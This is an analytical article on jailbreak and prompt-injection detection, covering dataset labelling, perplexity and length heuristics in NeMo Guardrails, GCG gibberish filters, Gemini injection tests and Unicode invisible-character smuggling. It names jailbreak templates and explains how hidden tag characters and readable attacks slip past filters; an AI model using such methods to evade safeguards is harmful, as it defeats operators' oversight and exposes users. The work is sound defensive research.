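This conclusion is stronger than the plot supports. Reducing 384 dimensions to two discards a lot of information, so groups that overlap on the plot may still be separable in the full space. General-purpose embeddings also strongly reflect a text's subject, while a classifier trained on jailbreaks can learn to give more weight to a single sentence that exempts the model from its rules. The team did not measure how often a detector would confuse the two groups. The plot does indicate that a check based on general similarity of meaning is most likely to wrongly flag people who play games and tell stories.

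### Two meanings of the same label

The boundary between a jailbreak and a story is also unclear in detectors' training data. Shen and colleagues took most of their labels from the platforms where they found the prompts. On FlowGPT, a prompt-sharing website, they counted a prompt as a jailbreak if it was tagged "jailbreak". As a check, three people independently labelled 200 regular prompts and 200 jailbreaks, and they agreed almost perfectly (Fleiss' kappa of 0.925, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is chance).

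Piet and colleagues examined the same collection for their own dataset and judged its labels inadequate for training a detector. They began with 3,219 prompts labelled as jailbreaks, more than twice as many as Shen and colleagues count, so the two teams may have used different versions of the data. Removing duplicates left 2,674. They then used keywords and text patterns to exclude 1,036 of these (39%), all from FlowGPT, as single-purpose roleplay. Many of the excluded prompts were long stories meant to draw explicit content from weakly protected models.

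They later sorted 1,320 prompts by hand and rejected 605. Some of these were more single-purpose jailbreaks, and others were harmful requests without any setup, harmless or borderline prompts, or instructions to human readers on how to use a prompt. The 938 reusable jailbreaks are therefore only 35% of the 2,674.

The disagreement is mainly about definitions. Shen and colleagues counted any prompt designed to get a model to break its developer's policy, so an explicit story can qualify. Piet and colleagues counted only reusable setups that work with any harmful request, which excludes a story about two particular characters. The difference shows in Shen and colleagues' tests, where GPT-3.5 readily drafted campaign emails when asked plainly but refused when the same request followed a setup from an erotic family of jailbreaks, because the character it was playing had no interest in emails.

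Neither definition suits every operator. If a service bans explicit content, most of the excluded prompts break its rules, although a content filter may be a better tool for them than a jailbreak detector. If a service allows such content between adults, flagging them would often be a false alarm.

Piet and colleagues also discarded the harmless half of the collection and replaced it with prompts from WildChat. They describe its sources as forums mostly devoted to roleplay and world-building, which may not represent how people use chatbots. That description is a little loose, because 89% of the harmless prompts came from FlowGPT and AIPRM, two websites where people publish prompts for others to reuse. But these polished templates do differ from the messages that users type.

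### What the labels teach a detector

More than a third of the prompts originally tagged as jailbreaks may be explicit or single-purpose stories. A classifier trained on those tags can learn to flag an erotic scene as a jailbreak even when nothing in the prompt addresses the model's rules.

The relabelled data removes that problem and also makes a detector less likely to rely on unpleasant words. The team paired each reusable setup with a different harmful request so that a detector couldn't simply memorise the requests. They also kept more than a thousand WildChat prompts on the harmless side even though a moderation tool had flagged a model's answers to them. These choices leave the setup as the most dependable signal.

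The discarded forum prompts were probably the best source of harmless roleplay setups. WildChat contains plenty of creative writing, but asking for a story is different from assigning the model a persona, a set of rules and a scoring system. If few of the harmless examples include that kind of setup, a detector is unlikely to learn how a game master differs from a jailbreak character.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a training set has 1,000 jailbreaks that all open with a scripted role, and 10,000 legitimate prompts, 50 of which also do. A detector that flags every scripted role would have a detection rate of 100% and a false-positive rate of 0.5% on this set. On a platform where 60% of legitimate prompts open with a scripted role, its false-positive rate would be 60%. This problem would not show up in testing if the test set came from the same sources as the training set.

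The remedy is to add harmless prompts that imitate jailbreaks to both sets. The most useful ones come in pairs that differ in only one respect. For example, one version of a game prompt might say that the game master can ignore the city's laws, while the other says that the model can ignore its developer's policies. If a detector gives both the same score, it has learned to recognize the game format rather than the jailbreak attempt.

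Testers should report the false-positive rate on these prompts separately from the rate on ordinary traffic, because the two can differ widely, as they did for the detector of hijacked agents described earlier.

Evaluators need to decide in advance how to label a harmless question that follows a known jailbreak setup, because the choice changes the measured error rates even if the detector stays the same. Piet and colleagues still call such a prompt a jailbreak. That label suits a defender who wants to find setups in circulation, but the flag looks like a mistake to an operator deciding whether to block an answer about, for example, rye bread.

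### A blocked story against a missed jailbreak

The last column of the threshold table gives the break-even point for blocking. On the character platform, the rule blocks 39 legitimate prompts for every jailbreak it stops, so blocking is worthwhile only if a missed jailbreak does more than 39 times as much harm as a wrongly blocked prompt. On the general assistant, the figure is 0.6, so blocking can be worthwhile even if the two do equal harm.

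The harm from a missed jailbreak depends mostly on its payload. A factor of 39 is easy to justify when the user wants working instructions for a chemical weapon, but a miss may do no harm when the user wants erotica on a service that permits it. Piet and colleagues add that a miss is not a problem when the model refuses anyway. A structural heuristic cannot distinguish these cases, because it ignores the payload. An operator who gives every missed jailbreak the same weight will therefore either block too many stories or guard too weakly against the few dangerous requests.

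Wrongly blocking one story usually does little harm, but these rules block the same people repeatedly, and some may leave. Proprietary models handled about 70% of OpenRouter's roleplay tokens in May 2025 and about 42% in late 2025. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that open models attract roleplay users partly because they have fewer content filters. Their records contain no prompts or refusals, so they cannot show that filtering caused the shift, which better or cheaper open models could also explain. If overblocking does drive users to models with weaker safeguards, it may move some of the risk to those models instead of reducing it.

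These wrong flags are a strong reason to judge the request inside the fiction by what the answer would let a reader do outside it. When Ilse's player forces a cellar door, the answer can be a few sentences about splintering wood. If a character recites accurate steps for making a poison, the steps work just as well for the reader, however convincing the story is. This standard does not flag the novelist, the bank trainer or the companion user, and it also applies to a jailbreak whose setup nobody has seen before.

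Checking the request itself is hard in a long roleplay, because the latest message may just be "go on", which means nothing by itself. Chatterji and colleagues had the same problem when sorting messages by topic, and give the example of a user who writes only "10 more". The check must therefore read at least part of the earlier conversation, which takes more computation than counting tokens.

Content checks can also misclassify fiction. Piet and colleagues' monitoring wrongly flagged some harmless prompts containing words such as "wound" or "harm", which are hard to avoid in a story about a battle. Many of the explicit stories that the team excluded contain no separate request to judge, because the story itself is what the user wants. For those prompts, the operator has to decide what kinds of fiction the service allows.

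## Scoring a prompt by length and predictability

Length alone is a weak signal, and phrase searches find only wordings that someone has already listed. Some checks therefore combine a prompt's length with its perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts the text.

### How perplexity works

A language model reads text one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. To score a finished prompt, a program looks up the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and averages the logarithms. Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, give the standard formula:

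perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(token i | all earlier tokens) )

Here n is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model assigns to each token. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of these probabilities. Suppose a text has four tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, the fourth root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

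If a random fragment with a probability of 1/16,384 replaces the last token, the product falls to 1/1,048,576 and the perplexity rises to 32. The perplexity is only about 4.3, however, if the same fragment ends a text of 100 tokens and the other 99 each have a probability of 1/4. Averaging over a long prompt can mask a short burst of nonsense, so many filters score small stretches of text separately.

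The score also depends on which model computes it, so a threshold set with one model is meaningless with another.

### Two signals that point in opposite directions

Programs, rather than people, generate the near-random strings with very high perplexity. The best-known program, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), searches for tokens that make a model comply, without favoring readable text.

A roleplay setup is more predictable than gibberish. A person wrote it in ordinary sentences, often repeating the same rules, and each paragraph gives the model more context for predicting the next. A long script can therefore have a lower perplexity than a short question, which provides almost no context. A filter that flags high perplexity will pass the script. Flagging low perplexity instead will block a novelist's prompts and still let gibberish through.

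NeMo Guardrails, an open-source library for adding checks to a chatbot, has a rule for each case. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection* describes both rules and gives their error rates, which makes the library a good example. The page's statement that jailbreak attempts typically have higher perplexity is true of gibberish, but the library's rule for long prompts relies on lower perplexity.

### NVIDIA's rule for long, fluent prompts

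The length-per-perplexity rule computes one number and flags the prompt if it is above 89.79:

score = length of the prompt / perplexity of the prompt

GPT-2-large, a small model from 2019, computes the perplexity. NVIDIA does not define the unit of length, but it is probably characters. The code reference, NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.library.jailbreak_detection.heuristics.checks*, lists the input as a Python string, and the length of a Python string is usually counted in characters. The published scores also fit this unit. Half of the legitimate prompts score 2.40 or less, and a 60-character question with a perplexity of 25 scores 2.40. If the unit were tokens, a 15-token question would need a perplexity of about 6 for the same score, and that is implausibly low for such a short text.

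The tabletop game from earlier, with Ilse as game master, has 640 tokens, or about 2,900 characters. If its perplexity is 25, it scores 2,900 / 25 = 116, and the rule flags it. The jailbreak template in the same comparison has 560 tokens, or about 2,500 characters, so at the same perplexity it scores 100 and is also flagged. If its wording were slightly less predictable, with a perplexity of 30, it would score 83 and would not be flagged. "How do I bake rye bread?" has 24 characters and would score 0.6 at a perplexity of 40.

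The formula can be turned round to give the shortest prompt that the rule flags at each level of perplexity.

| Perplexity | Shortest flagged prompt (characters) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 898 |
| 20 | 1,796 |
| 30 | 2,694 |
| 40 | 3,592 |

If most fluent English prompts fall in this range, the rule works much like a length cut-off and has the same weaknesses, though it is somewhat stricter for smooth or repetitive writing. The average prompt at OpenRouter in late 2025 had over 6,000 tokens. At four characters per token, a 6,000-token prompt has 24,000 characters and would pass only if its perplexity were about 267 or more.

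### Why the threshold misses most jailbreaks

NVIDIA computed the score for both jailbreaks and legitimate prompts. The jailbreaks came from several datasets, including AdvBench (a list of harmful requests), ToxicChat and the sharing website JailbreakChat. The legitimate prompts came from the same datasets, plus 1,000 examples from Dolly-15k, a set of ordinary instructions.

| Score | Jailbreaks | Legitimate prompts |
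|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| 25th percentile | 12.90 | 0.46 |
| Median | 47.32 | 2.40 |
| 75th percentile | 116.94 | 18.78 |
| Mean | 89.79 | 27.11 |
| Maximum | 1,380.55 | 3,418.62 |

The default threshold is 89.79, the mean score of the jailbreaks. A few very long prompts pull the mean far above the median of 47.32, so most jailbreaks score below the threshold. It detects 31.19% of them and wrongly flags 7.44% of the legitimate prompts.

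The legitimate scores are even more lopsided: their mean is eleven times their median, and more than three quarters of them fall below the mean. The highest score in the collection, 3,418.62, belongs to a legitimate prompt. Since perplexity cannot fall below 1, that prompt must have at least 3,419 characters. A threshold high enough to avoid every false alarm would also miss every jailbreak, because no jailbreak scores above 1,380.55.

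The percentiles also show roughly what other thresholds would do. Precision here uses the base rate of 0.27% from earlier.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.90 | 75% | Between 25% and 50% | 0.4% to 0.8% |
| 47.32 | 50% | Between 7.44% and 25% | 0.5% to 1.8% |
| 89.79 (default) | 31.19% | 7.44% | 1.1% |
| 116.94 | 25% | At most 7.44% | At least 0.9% |

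In 100,000 prompts, the default threshold would catch 84 of the 270 jailbreaks and wrongly flag about 7,420 legitimate prompts, or 88 for each jailbreak caught. The false-positive rate would have to fall from 7.44% to about 0.08%, at the same detection rate, for half of the flags to be right. There is no evidence in the published statistics that a different threshold could come close to that rate.

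The collection differs from live traffic. Some of its legitimate prompts come from datasets gathered to study attacks, so they may be longer or stranger than the messages a typical service receives. False alarms could be far rarer for an operator whose users send only short questions, and far more common for one whose users often paste in documents.

### What the length rule wrongly flags

People at NVIDIA read through the false positives and found some mislabelled examples and a substantial number of "system-like prompts", which resemble the standing instructions that operators write. Because some examples were mislabelled, the true false-positive rate is lower than 7.44%, though NVIDIA does not say by how much. Even if half of the false positives were really jailbreaks, the rate would be about 3.7%, and precision would be about 2% at the same detection rate.

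The system-like prompts are a more lasting problem, because plain, repetitive instructions are both long and predictable. The developers, players and companion users described earlier write almost exactly the kind of prompt this rule flags. NVIDIA describes the rule as generally safe for simple question answering and for services that look up documents to answer questions. That is reasonable, since most messages there are short, but it also implies that the rule does not suit a service where users write long setups.

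NVIDIA also warns that the rule is meant only for English and gives significantly more false positives on other text, including code. This is slightly surprising, because unfamiliar text should raise the perplexity and so lower the score. Code may trigger false positives because it can be repetitive. A long configuration file, for example, repeats the same few patterns, so it is easy to predict. With some other scripts, GPT-2's tokenizer splits a character into several pieces, and the later pieces are often easy to guess from the earlier ones. Both effects lower the perplexity per token, which raises the score even when the text is harmless.

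### NVIDIA's rule for gibberish

The prefix-and-suffix rule looks for machine-generated strings at either end of a prompt. It examines prompts of more than 20 words, where a word is anything between two spaces, and computes the perplexity of the beginning and the end separately. If either is above 1,845.65, it flags the prompt. Scoring the ends separately prevents a long, readable middle from lowering the perplexity score of a prompt that contains such a string.

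NVIDIA reports that the rule caught 49 of 50 prompts generated with GCG and wrongly flagged 0.04% of the legitimate prompts described above. At that rate, 100,000 legitimate prompts would produce about 40 false alarms, compared with about 7,420 under the length rule.

The detection rate is weaker evidence than it looks because NVIDIA set the threshold at the second-lowest perplexity among those same 50 prompts, which guaranteed that 49 of them would reach it. The rate doesn't measure how well the rule detects new attacks. If new GCG prompts came from the same distribution, about 96% of them should exceed the threshold, though this estimate is quite uncertain.

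The rule's precision depends on how many jailbreaks are GCG-style strings. With jailbreaks at a base rate of 0.27% of prompts, precision would be 87% if all of them were of this type. If only one in ten were and the rule missed the rest, it would be 40%, and at one in a hundred it would be 6%. Most shared jailbreaks are readable, so the lower figures are more realistic for a public chatbot. Even so, 40 false alarms in 100,000 prompts are few enough to accept in order to catch an attack that other rules may miss.

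One setting in NeMo Guardrails turns on both rules. Together they have a false-positive rate of at least 7.44%, mostly because of the length rule, even though the gibberish check is precise. An operator who wants only the gibberish check can set the length rule's threshold so high that it never fires.

### Earlier and later tests of gibberish filters

The idea dates from 2023, soon after GCG appeared. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) used five open models to compute perplexity for whole prompts and for windows of ten tokens. They set each threshold at the highest value among plain harmful requests from AdvBench. The filters caught nearly every GCG prompt. When the researchers made GCG's search favour readable strings as well, its attacks quickly lost their effect.

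The filters did much worse on harmless text. Jain and colleagues ran them on AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions, and reported the percentages that passed. The false-positive rates are 100% minus those figures.

| Model that computed perplexity | Whole prompt | Ten-token windows |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| Falcon-Instruct | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| Guanaco | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| ChatGLM | 4.4% | 2.5% |
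| MPT-Chat | 7.6% | 7.1% |
| Average | 6.3% | 8.9% |

Jain and colleagues concluded that rejecting about one ordinary prompt in ten would be untenable. They suggested applying other defences to flagged prompts instead of discarding them.

The gap between Jain and colleagues' 6.3% and NVIDIA's 0.04% is probably due largely to where each team set the threshold. Jain and colleagues set theirs just above the scores of a set of plain, readable requests, so any instruction with odder wording would trigger it. NVIDIA set its threshold near the bottom of the range of actual attacks, which lets through much more unusual but harmless text. The models and the harmless prompts also differed, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the threshold.

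Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested the method on a newer system, Gemini, in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*. They planted malicious instructions in emails that Gemini had to read. This is prompt injection rather than a user's jailbreak, but the filter is still used to separate readable text from unreadable text. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless emails, the filter caught 75% of the random-token attacks against Gemini 1.5 Flash and 68.75% of those against Gemini 1.5 Pro. It caught none of the natural-language attacks against Pro.

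Scoring short stretches of the email helped. With 20-token windows, the best size Shi and colleagues tried, the filter caught 81% of random-token attacks with no false positives and 90.5% at a false-positive rate of 0.5%. However, the harmless emails were all spam, a narrow sample of what people receive. The researchers expect code, web addresses and mathematics to cause more false alarms, and doubt that a single threshold can suit every subject.

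In a later round on Gemini 2.0, the most successful attack still worked more than 90% of the time, even with the filter set to a false-positive rate of 1%, which the team considers high.

### What the score costs to compute

Counting characters takes almost no time, but perplexity requires a language model to read the whole prompt. NVIDIA timed its rules on ten prompts of between 5 and 2,048 tokens. The averages were:

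| Setup | Ordinary processor | Graphics processor |
|---|---|---|
| Separate server in a Docker container | 2.06 seconds | 0.12 seconds |
| Inside the application | 3.23 seconds | 0.16 seconds |

GPT-2 can read at most 1,024 tokens at once, so longer prompts, which the length rule is meant to catch, take longer than these averages suggest. NVIDIA's *Use Jailbreak Detection Heuristics* presents the rules as a fast alternative that takes little computation compared with using a large model to judge whether each prompt is safe. This is fair if the operator has a spare graphics processor, but users would notice the delay on an ordinary processor.

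Shi and colleagues point out that measuring perplexity need not require much extra computation, because the model that answers the prompt calculates token probabilities anyway. An operator who uses those probabilities has to set a new threshold whenever the model changes.

If NeMo Guardrails cannot reach its detector, it allows the prompt through. It logs the failure but returns no error to the application that sent the prompt, so an operator who doesn't monitor the detector may not notice that it is no longer checking prompts.

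### Perplexity template by template

The tests above mostly treat readable jailbreaks as one group. Chen and colleagues scored each handwritten template separately. Their detection method uses a model's confidence in the first token of its answer, and they compared it with plain perplexity as a baseline. They reported the results as the area under the curve (AUC) that plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold.

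More simply, AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen jailbreak scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate prompt. The 60% given earlier for length in chat logs is the same kind of figure. Suppose two jailbreaks have perplexities of 12 and 35, and four legitimate prompts have perplexities of 20, 30, 50 and 60. The jailbreak scores higher in two of the eight pairs, so the AUC is 0.25. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means the score is no better than chance.

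A value below 0.5 means that jailbreaks tend to have lower perplexity than legitimate prompts, so flagging high perplexity does worse than chance. Flagging low perplexity instead would turn 0.25 into 0.75. The next table gives the range across the six open models that Chen and colleagues attacked.

| Type of jailbreak | AUC of perplexity |
|---|---|
| GCG strings | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| Dictated opening for the answer, one version | 0.96 to 0.97 |
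| Dictated opening for the answer, another version | 0.10 to 0.15 |
| "Evil confidant" role | 0.84 on five models, 0.39 on one |
| "Developer mode" role with rants | 0.55 |
| "AIM" role | 0.52 to 0.53 |
| "Developer mode" role, version 2 | 0.43 |
| Ban on refusals | Below 0.01 |

On three of the four roleplay templates, perplexity performs at chance or slightly worse. The "Evil confidant" result of 0.39 is hard to interpret. The other five values for that template are within 0.002 of one another, so the 0.39 may be an error or an oddity of the sample.

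The two templates that dictate how the answer must begin score at opposite extremes, so perplexity evidently depends on a template's exact wording rather than its purpose. Each template changes little from one request to the next, so all its copies have similar perplexity. An AUC of 0.43 therefore means that the template is less predictable than roughly 43% of the legitimate prompts.

Across the 13 handwritten templates that play a model's helpfulness against its safety training, perplexity had a mean AUC between 0.49 and 0.53, depending on the model. Perplexity separates several of these templates almost perfectly, but it is high for some and low for others, so the results offset each other and the average is close to chance.

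A designer could flag very low perplexity as well as very high perplexity. For the ban on refusals, the AUC below 0.01 means that a reversed rule would score above 0.99. However, Chen and colleagues took their legitimate prompts from public datasets of conversations, reasoning problems and language-understanding tasks. They suggest that these prompts have relatively high perplexity, which would explain why the filter works in reverse. The reversed rule would probably lose much of its advantage against legitimate prompts that are as fluent as a jailbreak, such as a novelist's style rules or Ilse's flooded city.

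A fairly high AUC doesn't guarantee a usable check either. Chen and colleagues also tested AutoDAN, a program that evolves readable jailbreaks from a handwritten one. For one model, perplexity had an AUC of 0.82 on these prompts. At the threshold they reported, it detected 93% of them and wrongly flagged 30% of legitimate prompts. If jailbreaks made up 0.27% of all prompts, fewer than one in a hundred flagged prompts would be a jailbreak, even if every jailbreak were of this type.

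## Finding invisible characters without breaking ordinary text

A single character that normally displays nothing can be enough to flag a prompt if it is in the wrong place, whereas a single odd token rarely is, because perplexity depends on every token in a stretch of text. A program can find these characters by looking up each character's number, which requires no language model and takes almost no time. Deciding which ones are out of place is harder, because Persian, Hebrew, Japanese and many emoji need some of them.

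### How one string becomes three texts

Computers store text as a sequence of numbers called code points, usually written in hexadecimal (base 16) after "U+", so the letter A is U+0041. How software processes the sequence determines what a recipient gets.

When a program displays text, it draws a shape for most code points but nothing for some. The Unicode Consortium gives many of these invisible code points a property called "default ignorable", which means that software that doesn't support them should leave them invisible.

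A filter compares the code numbers of characters and ignores their shapes. The Unicode Consortium's *Special Areas and Format Characters*, a chapter of the Unicode Standard, generally advises that spell-checkers and search functions skip invisible format characters when looking for matches. A word filter that follows this advice finds more words, but it also discards the evidence that somebody inserted the characters.

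The model receives text as tokens. When a character has no token of its own, many tokenizers can encode it as bytes, so even a very rare code point reaches the model in some form.

A harmless file in *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters*, an October 2024 post on the linguistics blog Language Log, shows how much displayed text, code points and bytes can differ. In a browser, the file appears to contain two square brackets with nothing between them. A short script lists 14 code points, because 12 invisible characters between the brackets spell the blog's name. A reader who printed the raw data found 51 bytes, including a line break. Several other readers saw gibberish between the brackets because their software had guessed the wrong encoding.

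Invisible characters are a much stronger signal than length or a scripted role because the model receives text that a person can't see, whereas the writer of a long setup can see all of it. Invisible text is also hard to type by accident, and ordinary English prompts rarely need it.

The error rates could therefore differ greatly from those of the earlier checks. Suppose only 1% of jailbreaks contain hidden text, and a rule finds all of those while wrongly flagging one legitimate prompt in 100,000. Among 100,000 prompts that include 270 jailbreaks, it would flag an average of about 2.7 jailbreaks and one legitimate prompt, for a precision of 73%.

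### The demonstrations of 2024

Hidden text became a public concern in January 2024, when the prompt engineer Riley Goodside posted an example in which invisible instructions in pasted text made ChatGPT create a picture with the image generator DALL-E. According to Language Log, the security researcher Johann Rehberger explained the method within days and released a tool that decodes such text. Rehberger suspected that models could read the characters because their training data had contained some.

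By late August 2024, Microsoft had fixed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let attackers use the same characters to steal data. In such an attack, the hidden text is in the model's answer, so an operator should scan replies as well as prompts. Ars Technica reported in October that hidden text still worked on some chatbots.

Those tests used models that have since been replaced. An operator can test a current model by sending it a harmless file like the one with the two brackets and asking what is between them.

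### The Tags block

The Tags block runs from U+E0000 to U+E007F. It contains 97 characters, most of them invisible counterparts of the letters, digits and punctuation on an English keyboard. The Unicode Consortium added them so that plain text could carry a label naming its language. Labeling text this way proved complicated and unnecessary, and the Consortium deprecated the characters in version 5.1 of the standard. It brought back all but one of them in versions 8.0 and 9.0 for use in emoji.

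The Unicode Consortium states that tag characters can express only tag values, not text. No language needs them for spelling, so a detection rule can be stricter about them than about any other invisible character. A run of tag characters that spells out a sentence has no legitimate use under the standard.

Characters from the Tags block are ordinarily used in flags. *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling*, from Amazon's cloud computing business AWS, explains that most country flags consist of two special letters for the country's code, but England, Scotland and Wales need a different method. England's flag is a black flag emoji followed by tag letters for "gbeng" and a character called the cancel tag, so six of its seven code points come from the Tags block. Scotland uses "gbsct" and Wales uses "gbwls". Emojipedia's *Emoji Flags Approved For England, Scotland, Wales*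 describes these three as the first flags approved under the method.

A context rule keeps a run of tag characters if it meets three conditions:

1. It comes directly after an emoji.
2. It ends with the cancel tag.
3. The letters in between spell a code on a list of real regions.

The third condition is the most important because the first two restrict only the shape of a sequence, not its contents. The Unicode Consortium's emoji standard, updated in 2026, supports this strictness. Conforming software must not display an invalid tag sequence as a proper emoji, though it may show that something is wrong.

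A list of three codes would cover nearly all real use, but Emojipedia's *Emoji Tag Sequence* notes that WhatsApp also supports a flag for Texas. According to the same page, every code in ISO 3166-2, the international list of regions and provinces, forms a valid sequence. An operator can allow the whole list at little risk, because each code has at most five letters and digits, too few to hold an instruction of any length.

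Editing can damage a flag emoji. If a program deletes the black flag but leaves the tags, six invisible characters remain with no emoji in front. The rule will report them, but a stray "gbeng" clearly comes from a flag emoji, and the check can record it as such.

### Zero-width characters

Zero-width characters take up no space, but they affect how the text around them breaks or connects. They are the hardest class to judge because some languages depend on them.

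| Character | Purpose in the standard | Where a rule should accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-width space, U+200B | Marks a possible word or line break in languages written without spaces | Between letters in Thai, Khmer, Myanmar or Japanese text |
| Zero-width non-joiner, U+200C | Keeps two letters from connecting | In Arabic-script and Indic words |
| Zero-width joiner, U+200D | Asks for a closer connection | In Indic words and between emoji |
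| Word joiner, U+2060 | Prevents a line break | Singly, between visible characters |
| Byte order mark, U+FEFF | Identifies the encoding at the start of a file | At the start of the text |
| Soft hyphen, U+00AD | Marks where a word may be hyphenated | Singly, inside a word |

An isolated zero-width space in the middle of an English word has no obvious purpose and can stop a word filter from matching, but in Persian, an invisible character in the middle of a word may be correct spelling. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) gives the example of the letters noon, alef, meem, heh, alef and yeh, which mean "names of" when written without a break and "a letter" when a zero-width non-joiner separates heh from the second alef. A filter that deletes all non-joiners changes the user's words before the model receives them.

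Indic scripts use both the zero-width joiner and the zero-width non-joiner. The Malayalam word for "eyewitness" is misspelt without its non-joiner. In Sinhala, the name "Sri Lanka" contains a joiner, and removing it changes the first syllable into a form that the Unicode Consortium calls unacceptable.

The same document sets out three conditions for telling these uses apart from meaningless ones:

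- A non-joiner may break a connection in a script whose letters join up, such as Arabic. The letter before it must be able to connect forwards and the letter after it must be able to connect backwards. Marks that don't affect joining may come between the first letter and the non-joiner.
- A non-joiner may follow a virama, the sign that removes a consonant's built-in vowel in Indic scripts, if there is a letter on each side of the pair.
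- A joiner may follow a virama that comes after a letter, unless a vowel sign comes next.

The Persian example meets the first condition, the Malayalam word the second and the Sinhala name the third. A program can check all three conditions with short patterns because the Consortium publishes the joining behaviour of every letter.

The Consortium wrote these conditions for identifiers, such as usernames and domain names, and they are too strict for running text. A writer may type a non-joiner out of habit after a letter that never connects to the next one. The non-joiner changes nothing on the screen and fails the first condition, but it isn't a sign of an attack. A teacher may put a joiner beside a single Arabic letter to show its connected form. A check on prompts should accept any single joiner or non-joiner next to a letter from a script that uses them, and use the strict conditions for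 further evidence.

The Consortium's default profile for identifiers is also unsuitable for checking prompts. Since version 15.0 it has excluded both characters, partly for security reasons. That may suit a programming language, but a chatbot that applied it to prompts would reject ordinary Persian.

#### Joiners in emoji

The joiner is also part of many emoji. A woman, a joiner and a rocket make a woman astronaut, and other professions work the same way. Family emoji consist of several people with joiners between them, as UnicodeFYI's *Emoji Sequences* illustrates. The male detective emoji has five code points, three of which are invisible: one joiner and two variation selectors.

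A scanner should therefore recognise whole emoji before it checks individual characters. The Unicode Consortium provides a pattern that quickly finds everything that might be an emoji. The pattern deliberately matches some sequences that aren't valid emoji, so the scanner then compares each match with the published list of emoji sequences. It allows any sequence on the list, with its joiners, selectors and tags intact.

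### Variation selectors

A variation selector specifies a particular form of the character before it. Sixteen run from U+FE00 to U+FE0F and another 240 from U+E0100 to U+E01EF, with a few more for Mongolian. The two that users meet most often determine whether a symbol such as a pencil appears as a coloured emoji or as a plain black shape. Phone keyboards insert the emoji selector automatically, so users may send dozens of these selectors without knowing they exist.

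East Asian text uses selectors to choose between forms of the same character. The Unicode Consortium defines 1,002 sequences for one group of Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters. These sequences preserve differences that normalization would erase when it converts variant forms of a text into one standard sequence. A separate database registers more forms.

A variation selector is suspicious when it doesn't change how the preceding character is displayed. This happens when the pair is not on one of three official lists (standardized variants, emoji and East Asian characters). The selector still reaches the model or any program that reads the stored text, so someone could use these selectors to carry hidden data.

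A detector can look up each variation selector together with the character before it, keeping the pair if it is on a list of valid pairs and flagging the selector if it isn't. Two selectors in a row are never valid, because the first character of a pair cannot be a selector. A long run of selectors is much stronger evidence than one invalid pair, which can have an innocent cause.

One such cause is a change of case. The Unicode Consortium gives the example of a capital M in a circle, which has an emoji form. When software converts it to lower case, the selector remains, but the new character has no emoji form, so the pair is invalid. Many filters convert text to lower case before searching it, so this check has to run on the original text, or the conversion will cause false alarms.

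The lists also need regular updates. The Consortium released version 18.0 of its emoji data in September 2026, and a check that uses older data may flag emoji recently added to phones.

### Direction controls

English runs from left to right, and Arabic and Hebrew run from right to left. When a Hebrew sentence contains an English product name or ends in a question mark, software has to work out which way each part should run. It usually does this automatically, but writers or their software can add invisible control characters to settle ambiguous cases.

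The standard has twelve such controls. Three are marks that work alone, each acting like an invisible letter with a fixed direction. The others open or close a stretch of text. Embeddings and isolates set the direction of a phrase within a longer text. Overrides force every character in the stretch to run one way, whatever its normal direction.

A Unicode direction override can make English letters appear in a different order from the one stored, so a person reads one sequence while the filter and the model receive another. The letters are all visible, so a check that looks only for hidden letters would miss the problem.

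A rule can keep marks, embeddings and isolates in any paragraph that contains Arabic, Hebrew or another right-to-left script. It should flag overrides around text with only Latin letters, because that text already has a clear direction. Marks in a purely English prompt are odd but have little effect, and they may come from a bilingual keyboard or a copied web page.

An unpaired control is weak evidence of tampering, even though it looks deliberate. The Unicode Consortium warns that cutting, copying, pasting and deleting can all separate a pair, and that few programs repair the damage correctly. The effect of an unclosed control also ends with the paragraph.

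### What copying leaves behind

Text from word processors and web pages can contain many characters that readers never notice. An automatic hyphenator, for example, may put a soft hyphen everywhere a word could break. If a user copies a few paragraphs of this text into a chatbot, the prompt can contain dozens of invisible characters inside English words. They appear one at a time, always between letters, where the word could plausibly be divided.

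A byte order mark belongs at the start of a file, but carelessly joining two files can leave one in the middle. A program can't always delete it safely, because Unicode also used to define this code point as a character that prevents line breaks. Since Unicode 3.2, new text can use the word joiner for that purpose instead, and the older meaning hardly matters in a chat prompt.

These remnants are recognisable because they are single characters of a few known types and don't spell anything. A check can ignore them or clean them up without counting them towards a flag. If it gives each one a point, as a simple score might, many of the false alarms will again go to people who paste long documents.

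### A harmless string, rule by rule

Suppose a language teacher sends a chatbot an English note containing a pencil emoji, the flag of England, and the Persian word for "a letter" with an exclamation mark. Nine tag characters left over from a test file follow the last full stop and spell "rye bread". The note contains 18 invisible characters in all.

| Part of the note | Invisible characters | What the rule finds | Result |
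|---|---|---|---|
| Pencil | One variation selector | The pair is on the emoji list | Keep |
| Flag of England | Five tag letters and a cancel tag | An emoji comes first, the run ends correctly, and "gbeng" is a real region | Keep |
| Persian word | One non-joiner | Heh can connect forwards and alef can connect backwards | Keep |
| Exclamation mark | One right-to-left mark | The paragraph contains right-to-left letters | Keep |
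| End of the note | Nine tag characters | No emoji comes first, and there is no cancel tag | Flag |

The right-to-left mark follows the exclamation mark and keeps it on the correct side of the Persian word. Without context, each of the first four rows might look suspicious. Deleting all 18 characters would change the meaning of a Persian word from "a letter" to "names of" and turn England's flag into a plain black flag.

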